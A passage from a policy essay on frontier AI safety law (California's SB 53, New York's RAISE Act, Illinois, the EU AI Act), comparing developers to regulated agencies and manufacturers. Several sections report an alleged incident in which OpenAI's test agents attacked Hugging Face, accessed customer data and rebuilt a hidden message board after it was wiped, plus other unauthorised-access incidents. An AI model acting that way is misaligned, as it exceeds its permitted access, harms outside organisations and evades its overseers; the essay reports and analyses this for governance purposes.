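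Even on the narrower view, voluntary promises aren't entirely outside the law. SB 53's ban on misleading statements applies to anything a frontier developer tells the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company that claimed to follow a voluntary policy while ignoring it could violate the ban, although breaking the policy alone would not. Older laws may also apply. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies, but relies on unfair-competition and nuisance law. But a company that openly deletes a voluntary promise doesn't owe the justification that SB 53 requires for changing a statutory framework.

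### What California removed before passage

SB 53 followed a much stricter 2024 bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, required them to be able to shut a model down, and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. Newsom objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of large models, while smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts, whose *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

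SB 53 was meant to put that report into practice, and earlier versions provided for more verification than the final one. The table draws on the September analysis and on the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a July hearing.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Law as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the framework | Testing, safeguards and other matters "in specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" ten topics |
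| Release of a model that would pose a catastrophic risk | Developer publishes its reasoning | No such duty |
| Risks from models used inside the company | Developer publishes its assessments | Developer sends confidential summaries to the state |
| Outside audits of compliance | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Changes to which companies the law covers | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
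| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

According to the September analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns. Technology industry groups opposed it or wanted amendments, while Anthropic and several AI safety groups supported it.

Some changes strengthened the law. Legislators lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. The July text required developers to write, implement and publish a safety protocol, and the final law adds an explicit duty to comply with it and the ban on misleading statements about compliance. Legislators made developers' commitments more clearly binding, but they also removed the detail and audits that would have helped prove a breach.

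Under the duty to explain a dangerous release, the developer that deleted its promise of a filter would have had to publish why it went ahead with any release that posed a catastrophic risk, how it reached the decision and what its tests couldn't establish. Under the final law, it must justify the change to its framework and summarise its risk assessment, but it doesn't have to explain why it thought the risk worth taking.

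### How detailed a framework should be

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. One co-author now works at the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' risk summaries. Another, who helped lead the governor's expert group, now works at Anthropic.

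The report defends the law's flexibility. AI changes so quickly that early rules could lock in bad policies, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Ziosi and colleagues think SB 53 avoids both problems, because companies that know the technology design their own precautions and disclose evidence that legislators can use later. They don't think it should be the last law on the subject.

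But California has few ways to make frameworks more detailed. Legislators dropped the words "in specific detail", and SB 53 gives no agency the power to write standards for frameworks. The attorney general could sue over a framework that barely covered the ten topics, but the statute gives a court little to measure it against. Companies also have a reason to be vague, since they risk a penalty for every exact promise they break.

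OpenAI's statutory framework describes three tiers of ability in cyberattacks. A model in the highest tier could, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. But the framework doesn't assign particular safeguards to each tier. OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures that suit the model, and uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Most of the framework's tiers for loss of control are still exploratory. An outsider could use the tiers to argue that a model is dangerous, but would struggle to prove that OpenAI had released it without a required safeguard.

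More detail would probably mean more revisions, but that may be an acceptable price, because outsiders can detect revisions more easily than loose readings.

The Carnegie report describes "trust but verify" laws as empowering government bodies to check companies' claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) disputes this for SB 53, arguing that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's text supports that argument, at least on whether a developer is following its framework. The state receives incident reports and summaries of risk assessments, but the developers write them, and SB 53 itself gives no official a right to inspect the tests behind them.

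### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's law resembles California's but gives a state agency a larger role. The state legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to SB 53, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that lawmakers replaced much of the text with California's, including its definition of covered models, but kept several provisions of their own.

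Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have the power to make rules. California legislators would have to pass another law to demand more detail in vague frameworks, but New York's office might be able to demand it by regulation, depending on how far its power extends. New York would then also have to oversee the office, which, like any other agency, could drift from what legislators wanted.

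Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers won't need a framework until 1 January 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an engrossed text from before final passage, copies California's ten topics and its 30-day revision rule almost word for word.

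A promise to use a filter would therefore have much the same legal force in Illinois, except that from 2028 an independent auditor must check every year whether each large developer has complied. A developer that had applied its filter only to its chatbot would have to defend that reading of the promise to the auditor. But if it had deleted the promise and published its reasons on time, the auditor would have no breach to report.

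From 2027, Illinois will also prohibit large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts. The rule resembles a licence requirement, but the developer doesn't have to show that its models are safe.

In the European Union, a regulator can judge whether a company's safety framework is adequate. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", by default those trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The regulator can also consider other measures when deciding which models qualify, such as a model's abilities and number of users. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way for companies to meet these duties. Each company that signs it writes a safety and security framework,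 which the European Commission's AI Office can assess. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the public summary of the framework OpenAI wrote for the code.

The AI Office therefore doesn't have to wait for a company to break its own framework. It could object that a filter covering only chatbot users was too weak, or that the framework no longer met the code once the developer had deleted the filter. The effect would depend heavily on how strict the office was, but the developer would have to satisfy an outside body. The code also seems to call for information that isn't on California's list. A sample framework that METR (2025) drew mainly from the code includes a section for estimating when the developer's models will reach higher risk tiers.

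OpenAI promises in its document that if it finds it hasn't followed the EU code, it will draw up and carry out a plan to correct the failure. It makes no equivalent promise about SB 53, although breaking its own framework could lead to a penalty under that California law.

### Control through OpenAI's structure

California's attorney general has also used an older power, the oversight of charities, to influence who makes decisions at OpenAI. The company began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, which pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorney general could have challenged the plan, but in October 2025 signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI that let the restructuring go ahead on certain conditions.

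Under the memorandum, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps a Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require extra safeguards, and it can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On questions of safety, the new company's directors may consider only its mission, not its shareholders' profits.

The attorney general's memorandum with OpenAI resembles statutory control, although it is an agreement with one company and not a law. The attorney general settled who could decide but not what they should decide, as a legislature does when it creates an independent commission. The committee's power doesn't depend on the wording of a framework, so it could still require a filter if OpenAI deleted its promise to use one. OpenAI also can't change the memorandum by itself.

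However, the committee doesn't have to use its power to halt a release, and outsiders may never learn why it let one go ahead. It also has less say over changes to the statutory framework than over releases. OpenAI's legal department manages those changes, and the company presents material ones to the committee "for oversight", but doesn't state that the committee must approve them. The power to halt a release also doesn't prevent harm during testing, which is when OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face.

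### Federal law and the state rules

Congress could override much of what the states have done. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation shortly before Hochul first signed the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, but an executive order can't repeal a state law.

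People who want a federal law disagree about what it should contain. Anthropic favours a national version of SB 53's main duties, with flexible standards, a published framework and a ban on lying about compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers SB 53 too weak to be the basis of a federal law, and quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". Its objection is strongest if the federal law also stops states from going further, because Illinois could then lose its audits and New York could lose its rulemaking office.

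Conflicting state rules, which companies often cite when arguing for a single federal law, look like a smaller problem for frontier AI than for some other subjects. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as similar enough to form a de facto national standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes a broad consensus emerging among governments and companies, but warns that seemingly minor disagreements over definitions and scope have often held up legislation.

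Another option is for the federal government to test models itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, to evaluate frontier models before release. The centre couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would be effective only if the centre had enough staff and tools to keep pace with every release.

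Such tests would give the government its own evidence about a model that no developer could change by rewriting its framework. But they wouldn't require a developer to keep its promises. If Congress replaced the state laws with a testing requirement alone, a developer that released its model without the promised filter would no longer be breaking a frontier AI law.

Developers could also choose to follow federal rules instead of state ones. California and New York can accept an equivalent federal standard in place of their own incident-reporting rules. Under the engrossed Illinois bill, a developer that follows an approved federal standard can count as complying with the entire act. That standard must include comparable incident reporting and independent audits, but it doesn't have to require developers to follow a published framework.

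## How a developer's discretion differs from an agency's

State laws that make developers follow their own frameworks treat those frameworks somewhat like an agency's mandate, as texts that limit later decisions. But McCubbins and colleagues developed their theory for bodies that a legislature creates, funds and instructs. OpenAI and Anthropic were training models before any state had a frontier AI law, they raise their own money, and they wrote their own commitments. Some of these differences undermine the theory's conclusions, and others make limits set in advance more useful for controlling developers than for controlling agencies.

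### Delegated and original discretion

An agency has only the powers that a statute gives it. Under the American rules described in Caputo (2025), *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and on questions of major significance it must be extremely explicit about what it is delegating. Caputo draws lessons from these rules for delegating decisions to AI systems, not for regulating companies, but they also show how a company's position differs. The EPA could no longer set air quality standards under the Clean Air Act if Congress repealed it, whereas developers could go on training and releasing models, with fewer duties than before, if California repealed SB 53.

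The EPA has only the discretion that Congress delegates to it, but most of a developer's discretion doesn't have to be granted, because a company may do anything the law doesn't forbid. If legislators forget to mention models that a company uses only internally, an agency would therefore lack the power to restrict those models, and the company could use them without permission.

Legislators can limit an agency's discretion by granting it few powers, because it may not do anything they haven't authorised. To limit a company's discretion, they have to foresee each danger and forbid it. A licence is the nearest equivalent to a narrow grant of power, because the state prohibits an activity and then permits it on conditions. The state could then refuse permission for a model whose dangers no legislator had foreseen.

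Part of a developer's discretion does look delegated. Legislators need somebody to judge how dangerous a new model is, and SB 53 leaves most of that work to the company. McCubbins and colleagues describe an agent's work as costly to the agent but beneficial to the principal. Safety testing fits this description, since the public benefits while the developer bears the expense and the delay. But no legislature asked the company to build or sell the model, so the theory is more likely to apply to tests, thresholds and reports than to the business as a whole.

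### A mandate the company writes itself

An agency drifts when it departs from what a legislature decided, whereas a developer drifts when it departs from its own promises, which may never have been what legislators wanted.

Suppose legislators want outside experts to test each new model for eight weeks before release. One developer promises six weeks in its framework but later cuts this to three. It has drifted three weeks from its promise and is five weeks short of what legislators want. A second developer promises three weeks from the start and keeps its word. It hasn't drifted, but its models get the same three weeks of testing as the first developer's.

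A law that stopped the first developer from weakening its promise would hold it to six weeks, which is better than three, but no legislator chose that figure. The law might also lead companies to promise less, since a developer that can't take back a promise of six weeks has a reason to start at three. An agency can't limit its obligations this way, because it doesn't choose its own mandate.

A developer's safety framework is more like an EPA regulation than like the Clean Air Act, because the developer writes it and can change it. The EPA writes and can amend its regulations, but only through the process Congress set. Procedural control can therefore work on rules that an agent writes, provided the legislature controls how the agent changes them. California controls little of how a developer changes its framework.

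### Budgets, appointments and court orders

McCubbins and colleagues describe the standard solution to a principal-agent problem as agreeing on pay that depends on results, then monitoring the agent's performance. Congress can do something similar with an agency's annual budget. But a developer's money comes from customers and investors, who may not notice that it has shortened its tests. A governor also cannot dismiss the company's chief executive or move its safety staff to another department.

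A government's threat to stop buying AI services is not very convincing if cancelling the contract would hurt the government itself. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that governments depend on AI companies for their own operations and, in some cases, for investment and taxes.

Courts provide some substitutes. After OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Bonta could sue under existing law, whereas most serious punishments for an agency need a new statute. Penalties also fall on different people. Cutting the budget of the veterans' hospitals would hurt patients, but a large fine on a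 developer would mainly hurt its owners.

California may gain a stronger tool in court orders that pause risky AI models. In September 2026 Governor Newsom set up a working group on strengthening the state's AI safety laws, and Anthropic sent him its proposals in October. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the main one. Independent evaluators would report risks to the attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model that posed a near-term risk of catastrophic harm. The court could stop the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. OpenAI's recommendations supported shutdown controls and auditors working inside companies, but not these court orders.

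Such an order would work much like the veto points that legislatures add to an agency's procedures, except that three parties would have to act in turn. The evaluators would have to find the danger early enough, the attorney general take it seriously, and a judge agree. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that outsiders can currently ask, warn or publish at most laboratories, but can't stop anything.

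The theory's claim that politicians can't rely on threats therefore also holds for developers, but for a different reason. Congress may lack the votes to use its strong tools against an agency, whereas a state attorney general can act against a developer without a vote but has few tools that work before the harm occurs.

### Owners, rivals and the option of moving

Agency officials may want a larger budget or a different policy, but unlike developers, they have no shareholders. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many with commitments lasting years. They conclude that investors who have bet on speed won't let the companies slow down. That slightly overstates the case, since Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But payments still fall due during a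 pause, so a long one would be much harder to afford.

Legislators tend to give an agency more freedom when its leaders share their aims. Legislators can't choose a developer's leaders or owners, so they have less reason to rely on the developer's goodwill.

Competition complicates the comparison further, because a company may sincerely want a limit that it won't observe alone. Suppose two developers can each release a model now or test it for three more months. Each values releasing alone at 4, both waiting at 3, both releasing at 2, and waiting alone at 0. If the other waits, a developer gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If the other releases, it gets 2 by releasing and 0 by waiting. Both therefore release and get 2, whereas a law that made both wait would give each 3.

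An agency seldom faces competitive pressure to abandon a commitment, since no competitor issues rival air quality standards. Developers do face it, which supports an argument for control in advance that McCubbins and colleagues didn't need. A statute can make a promise practical to keep by imposing it on every serious rival. If a rival is beyond the law's reach, the developer that is covered gains nothing by obeying. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar point about countries, saying that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down.

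Unlike an agency, a company can also move or threaten to move. How much this matters depends on what the law regulates. California's law on training data, for example, applies to systems available to Californians, so a developer that moved its offices to Texas would still have to comply unless it gave up its Californian customers. A rule about training or internal use would be easier to avoid if it applied only to work done in the state, because the company could do that work elsewhere and still sell the finished model in California. That weakens state control over the period before release, when legislators have the most to gain from acting early.

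### What a court could test a framework against

A court can review an agency's decision without knowing whether it was the right one. Caputo explains that judges check whether the agency gave reasons and considered the whole record. These must be the agency's actual reasons, not justifications it thought of later. The court can also compare the decision with the statute, which the agency did not write.

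A judge reviewing a developer in California would have several possible standards, each with a gap.

| Standard | What a court could ask | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's ten topics | Does the framework cover each one? | Weak promises on all ten |
| The framework's own text | Did the developer do what it promised? | A promise it never made, or deleted in time |
| The developer's public statements | Did they mislead people about catastrophic risk? | A dangerous decision that it described honestly |
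| General law, such as public nuisance | Did its conduct interfere with rights the public shares? | Dangers too uncertain to prove before they cause harm |

None of these lets a court decide whether the framework is good enough. For that, the court would need a standard from outside the company, such as the "near-term risk of catastrophic harm" in Anthropic's proposal.

SB 53 also doesn't require anything like the EPA's public file, so a developer doesn't have to show that it answered contrary evidence. If the developer's security team objected in writing, a court couldn't overturn the release merely because managers ignored the objection. The court would need to find that they had broken a promise, misled the public or violated some other law.

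Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a record that could fill part of this gap. Before acting on an important decision, a company would write down who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and what they said, who made the decision, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse it. The company would later add what happened. A supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. The record resembles a docket, and a court could use it to check whether the reasons a company gives now are the ones it had at the time. But the proposal starts with voluntary publication, and Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a record achieves little if it can't lead to any consequences.

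Courts would also have to decide how much weight to give a developer's reading of its own framework. The Supreme Court has stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the statutes they administer because, as Caputo puts it, deference gave them too much autonomy. The case for deferring to a company seems weaker still, because the company wrote the unclear text and could have clarified it. Judges often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 doesn't specify whether they should treat a framework the same way.

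The remedies also differ. When a court annuls an EPA rule, the previous rule can take effect again. A developer's model release doesn't replace an earlier rule, so a judge would have to design an order, such as one requiring the developer to withdraw the model or add a safeguard, and would need technical advice to do so.

### Who knows what, and how soon

Agencies know more than the legislators who oversee them, and the gap between AI developers and their overseers is probably wider, because the developer has the model, the test results and the people who can interpret them. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The incidents may have varied a great deal in seriousness,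 and the figures come from one side of a lawsuit. If the figures are right, anyone relying on the company's publications would have known of about a third of the incidents.

Sometimes even the developer doesn't learn of an incident until later. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

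In the usual model, the agent knows what it has done and may hide it, but an AI developer may not know. A penalty for misleading statements discourages hiding, but it can't make a company disclose something it hasn't noticed. A duty to keep logs and search them would help with both problems. The theory's case for procedural controls applies well here, because legislators can require a search without knowing what it will find.

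Speed makes later correction harder. Congress took five years to respond to the court ruling on clean air, while Anthropic made its last four policy revisions in under five months. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. A legislature can't intervene in events that fast, so it must either rely on rules already in place or act afterwards. But detailed technical rules would go out of date quickly, which sharpens the familiar conflict between control and expertise. This favours rules about who must check a model, and when, over rules about which test they must use.

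### Free speech and trade secrets

If Congress orders an agency to publish its evidence, the agency cannot object on free speech grounds, but a company given a similar order can. According to Lawfare, requiring a company to publish information about its products regulates the company's speech, so American courts test the requirement against the First Amendment. A company can also argue that forced disclosure takes its trade secrets, which can count as property, without compensation.

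Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has made both arguments against California's AB 2013. Since 1 January 2026, the law has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of the training data for any generative AI system that Californians can use. The summary must address twelve topics, such as the data's sources, its approximate size and whether it includes personal information. The law has no special rules for catastrophic risk, but the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Center also argues that outsiders can't tell whether a company has removed that data unless the company discloses what it used.

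xAI sued in December 2025 and asked for a preliminary injunction, an early order that would have suspended enforcement against it while the case continued. Much depends on which First Amendment test the courts apply. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. California wants a much easier test that courts use for purely factual, uncontroversial disclosures. Between them is intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.

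Judge Jesus Bernal chose the middle test and refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces his main reasoning. He thought the law probably concerned commercial speech, because it gives people information they can use to choose an AI model. xAI had argued that California was indirectly trying to influence what the company's models express. The judge found nothing in the statute to support this, and noted that the comments about biased data came from a labour federation, not from legislators.

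Although the ruling favored California, Judge Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" on free speech, though not a likelihood. Later evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers, or that the law demands more than it needs to.

xAI's other claims fared worse. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, the company offered no proof that it had unique datasets or methods that disclosure would destroy. The judge also rejected, for now, the argument that the law was too vague, observing that xAI used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" with ease in its own complaint. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted fairly general summaries. If California accepts those, xAI will find it harder to argue that complying means giving away secrets.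 One fact helps xAI, however. The law covers models released since 2022, before it existed, so the company could say that it had expected to keep the information confidential.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard arguments on 18 November 2026. By 28 November it had not published a decision, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The district judge has paused the rest of the case in the meantime, and developers must still publish their summaries. The appeal concerns only whether to block enforcement temporarily, so the main constitutional questions will remain open unless the judges choose to address them.

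Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* says a broad ruling could also endanger the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a stronger basis for suing. Lawyers and campaigners on California's side think xAI will probably lose, but worry about the consequences if it wins.

SB 53 is safer from legal challenge than AB 2013 in that it lets developers redact trade secrets. But it may be more vulnerable because a framework contains a company's judgements about which catastrophes are plausible and how much risk to accept. A court might hesitate to call those purely factual, as it could a dataset's origin. In a climate reporting case, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and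 climate-related financial risk (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). Statements about catastrophic AI risk look more like the blocked disclosures, though a judge might give more weight to SB 53's purpose of preventing mass casualties.

Companies can invoke the same right to challenge limits on their products. In July 2026 xAI challenged a Minnesota ban on AI tools that turn ordinary pictures of people into realistic nude ones. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that a federal court refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed that decision as well.

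These cases expose a weakness in the analogy, because a developer can ask a court to strike down its statutory duties as a violation of its own rights, and an agency normally can't. The duty to follow a framework looks fairly secure, because it regulates what a company does. The duty to publish one is more vulnerable to challenge, and fire-alarm oversight depends on publication. Without it, a state might still collect frameworks confidentially and enforce them itself, but journalists and watchdogs could no longer check a developer's releases against its commitments.

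### Whether a release can be undone

McCubbins and colleagues argued that an agency can change the status quo in a way its original supporters can't reverse, because at least one of them now prefers the new policy. A developer can do something similar without breaking any law.

Suppose the leading developers all test new models for six weeks, by custom. One chamber of a state legislature wants four weeks, the other wants eight, and the governor wants ten. The developers then cut their tests to five weeks. The chamber that wants four prefers five weeks to six, so it will block any bill to restore the old practice. It would accept six again only if the developers cut testing to two weeks or less. A small weakening of an industry norm can therefore carry less risk of legislation for companies than a large one.

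Unlike in the agency case, legislators never bargained over the six weeks, so they have lost only a custom that suited some of them. The direction of drift is also easier to predict. McCubbins and colleagues thought all sides might accept limits in advance because each risked losing if the agency moved the wrong way. Competition usually pushes developers towards shorter tests, so a chamber that already wants shorter tests has little to fear from leaving developers free. It might still accept a limit out of concern about an accident, but the risk of drift gives it less reason to.

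The argument also doesn't cover violations of the statute. If a statute requires six weeks and a developer stops after five, the legal standard is still six, and the attorney general can enforce it without a vote in either chamber. The status-quo problem arises when the developer acts within its discretion, by reading a promise loosely or rewriting it. Correcting this may require new legislation, which can take a long time even with the industry's support. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a comprehensive federal AI bill was still before Congress in mid-November 2026, although OpenAI and Anthropic backed it.

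Some consequences would outlast even a law that passed easily.

| What the developer does | What a later law or court order could change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a model through its own servers | It could end access | Harm already done, and whatever rivals learned from the model |
| Publishes the model's weights | It could stop the developer from distributing more copies | Copies that other people already hold |
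| Uses a model in its own research | It could forbid further use | Discoveries and later models that the research produced |
| Weakens its framework | It could require the old promise again | Models released in the meantime, and weaker promises that rivals copied |

A model is close to impossible to recall only if its developer has published the weights. A company can switch off a model on its own servers within hours, which is easier than repealing a regulation. But businesses and hospitals may already depend on the model, and they will oppose its withdrawal. A popular release can therefore change what politicians want as well as the policy in force, because some of their constituents would lose something if the model were withdrawn.

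Industry norms are easier to reverse than the copying of a model's weights. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, and that Sam Altman did the same for OpenAI. Competitors can evidently copy stronger practices as well as weaker ones without legislation.

Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that control over irreversible decisions is meaningful only if someone can prevent or limit them beforehand. This supports statutory control more directly than the voting argument does, because it holds even if every legislator agrees. It also suggests that intervening at release is sometimes too late, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The intruders accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI wiped the message board that its AI agents had been using to communicate, but the agents built another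 within days of the tests restarting.

### Principal and agent, or government and manufacturer

The analogy with agencies can be defended even though governments don't create developers. An insurer doesn't give a driver the power to drive either, yet it has to pay for behaviour it can't see. Governments likewise rely on developers to find dangers in their own models, can't easily check the work, and can make only weak threats if it is poor. It therefore makes sense to decide beforehand who must test a model, what they must record and whom they must tell, as legislators do with agencies.

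Bonta instead compares AI developers to manufacturers. "Whether it's a car or a toy, the law is simple", he said when announcing the suit against OpenAI: companies shouldn't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards. A government can regulate brakes without regarding the carmaker as its agent. It can set a standard, inspect the cars and punish the company if they fail, whatever the company promised.

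This approach has an advantage over enforcing frameworks. A developer that released a dangerous model would be liable even if it had promised nothing, and one that broke an unusually cautious promise without harming anybody might not be. Companies would have no reason to promise less, because the standard wouldn't come from their promises. The state could also strengthen the standard without waiting for a company to amend its framework.

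But the approach needs a standard that someone can apply. Regulators know how to measure a car's stopping distance, but there is no equally settled way to measure whether a model will deceive its testers or help a novice build a weapon. OpenAI answered Bonta's suit by saying that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge. That doesn't excuse the company, since a whole industry can be careless, but it shows that a judge would have little agreed practice to rely on.

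The two approaches therefore suit different parts of a developer's work. Ordinary law works better when the public can state what it won't accept, such as unauthorised access to another company's computers, and a legislature then gains little by treating the developer as its agent. But if the law has to rely on the developer's own judgement of an unfamiliar danger, the legislature faces the same problems as when it delegates to an agency, and has the same reason to require fixed procedures. The amount of work in each category will change as governments learn to test models themselves.

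## Other industries that must write and follow their own safety plans

Governments relied on companies to assess their own hazards long before frontier AI models existed. Food processors and chemical plant operators write safety plans under government rules, and aircraft makers check some of their own designs on the government's behalf. Researchers and investigators have studied some of these arrangements long enough to see where they changed companies' behavior.

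### Rules about equipment, results or planning

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies safety rules by the stage of a company's work at which they apply. A regulator worried about contaminated meat could require every plant to install a particular machine (a technology-based rule) or limit the bacteria in the finished meat (a performance-based rule). Under management-based regulation, which California uses for AI frameworks, each plant would have to work out where its own meat could become contaminated and plan how to prevent it.

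A technology rule works well if plants are alike and change slowly, because officials can find one good method for all of them. A limit on results can suit very different plants if officials can measure the results cheaply. Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for regulating companies' planning when neither condition holds, because companies know much more than officials about what could go wrong and how to prevent it.

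Frontier AI seems to suit management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer count an industry as varied if its technology keeps changing, as AI's does, even though the few large developers work in similar ways. Nobody can easily measure how far a safeguard has reduced the chance of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. But the same problems make it hard for officials to recognise good management, so management-based regulation may be both the best option available for AI and difficult to enforce.

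Coglianese and Lazer also show why a company might prefer not to look for dangers. Suppose a study of a factory has a 10 percent chance of finding a change that would save $1 million. On average the study is worth $100,000, so the company will pay for it if it costs less than that. But if the study also has a 10 percent chance of uncovering a danger that the regulator would make the company fix at a cost of $2 million, the average result becomes a loss of $100,000, and the company would turn the study down even if it were free.

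The law can penalise a company that doesn't plan. If the study costs $50,000, the expected penalty must exceed $150,000 to make planning worthwhile for the company. But the company could avoid both the penalty and the $2 million repair by paying for a careless study that finds nothing, unless someone can tell it was careless. An AI developer has a similar incentive when it decides how hard to test a model for an ability that would require expensive safeguards.

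### Pollution plans in fourteen states

In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted management-based rules for toxic chemicals. Manufacturers had to review their production processes and develop their own goals and procedures for reducing risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested whether this worked by comparing changes at plants that had to plan with changes at plants that didn't, using data on just over 31,000 plants across the country.

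Massachusetts reported an 87 percent fall in toxic emissions and partly credited its planning law. Coglianese and Lazer point out that many New England states without a comparable law also did better than the national average. If emissions would have fallen anyway, a before-and-after comparison overstates the law's effect.

Bennear found that the total weight of toxic chemicals released fell more at plants subject to the planning rules. These plants were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by using less of a chemical. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* found strong evidence that pollution-prevention programmes can affect toxic releases.

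This is better evidence than most management-based rules have, but it has weaknesses. States that adopted planning laws may have differed from the others in ways that also reduced pollution. The plants reported the data themselves, and *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms* notes that closer monitoring could make reported releases go up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify them. Measuring releases by total weight also counts a pound of a mild chemical the same as a pound of a very dangerous one.

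Massachusetts required companies to write plans but not to follow them, and it kept the plans from the public. Even so, about 80 percent of the facilities in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. The state had told companies that planning would help them find reductions that made economic sense, and a company already has a financial reason to waste less of an expensive chemical.

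A duty to plan is therefore most likely to work without further enforcement where safety also saves the company money. Some AI safeguards fit this description, such as protecting model weights from theft, because the weights are valuable property. But a developer that delays a release while its rivals go ahead may get nothing in return, so a law that required it to plan for delays but not to carry them out would probably achieve little.

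### Food safety plans and missing hazards

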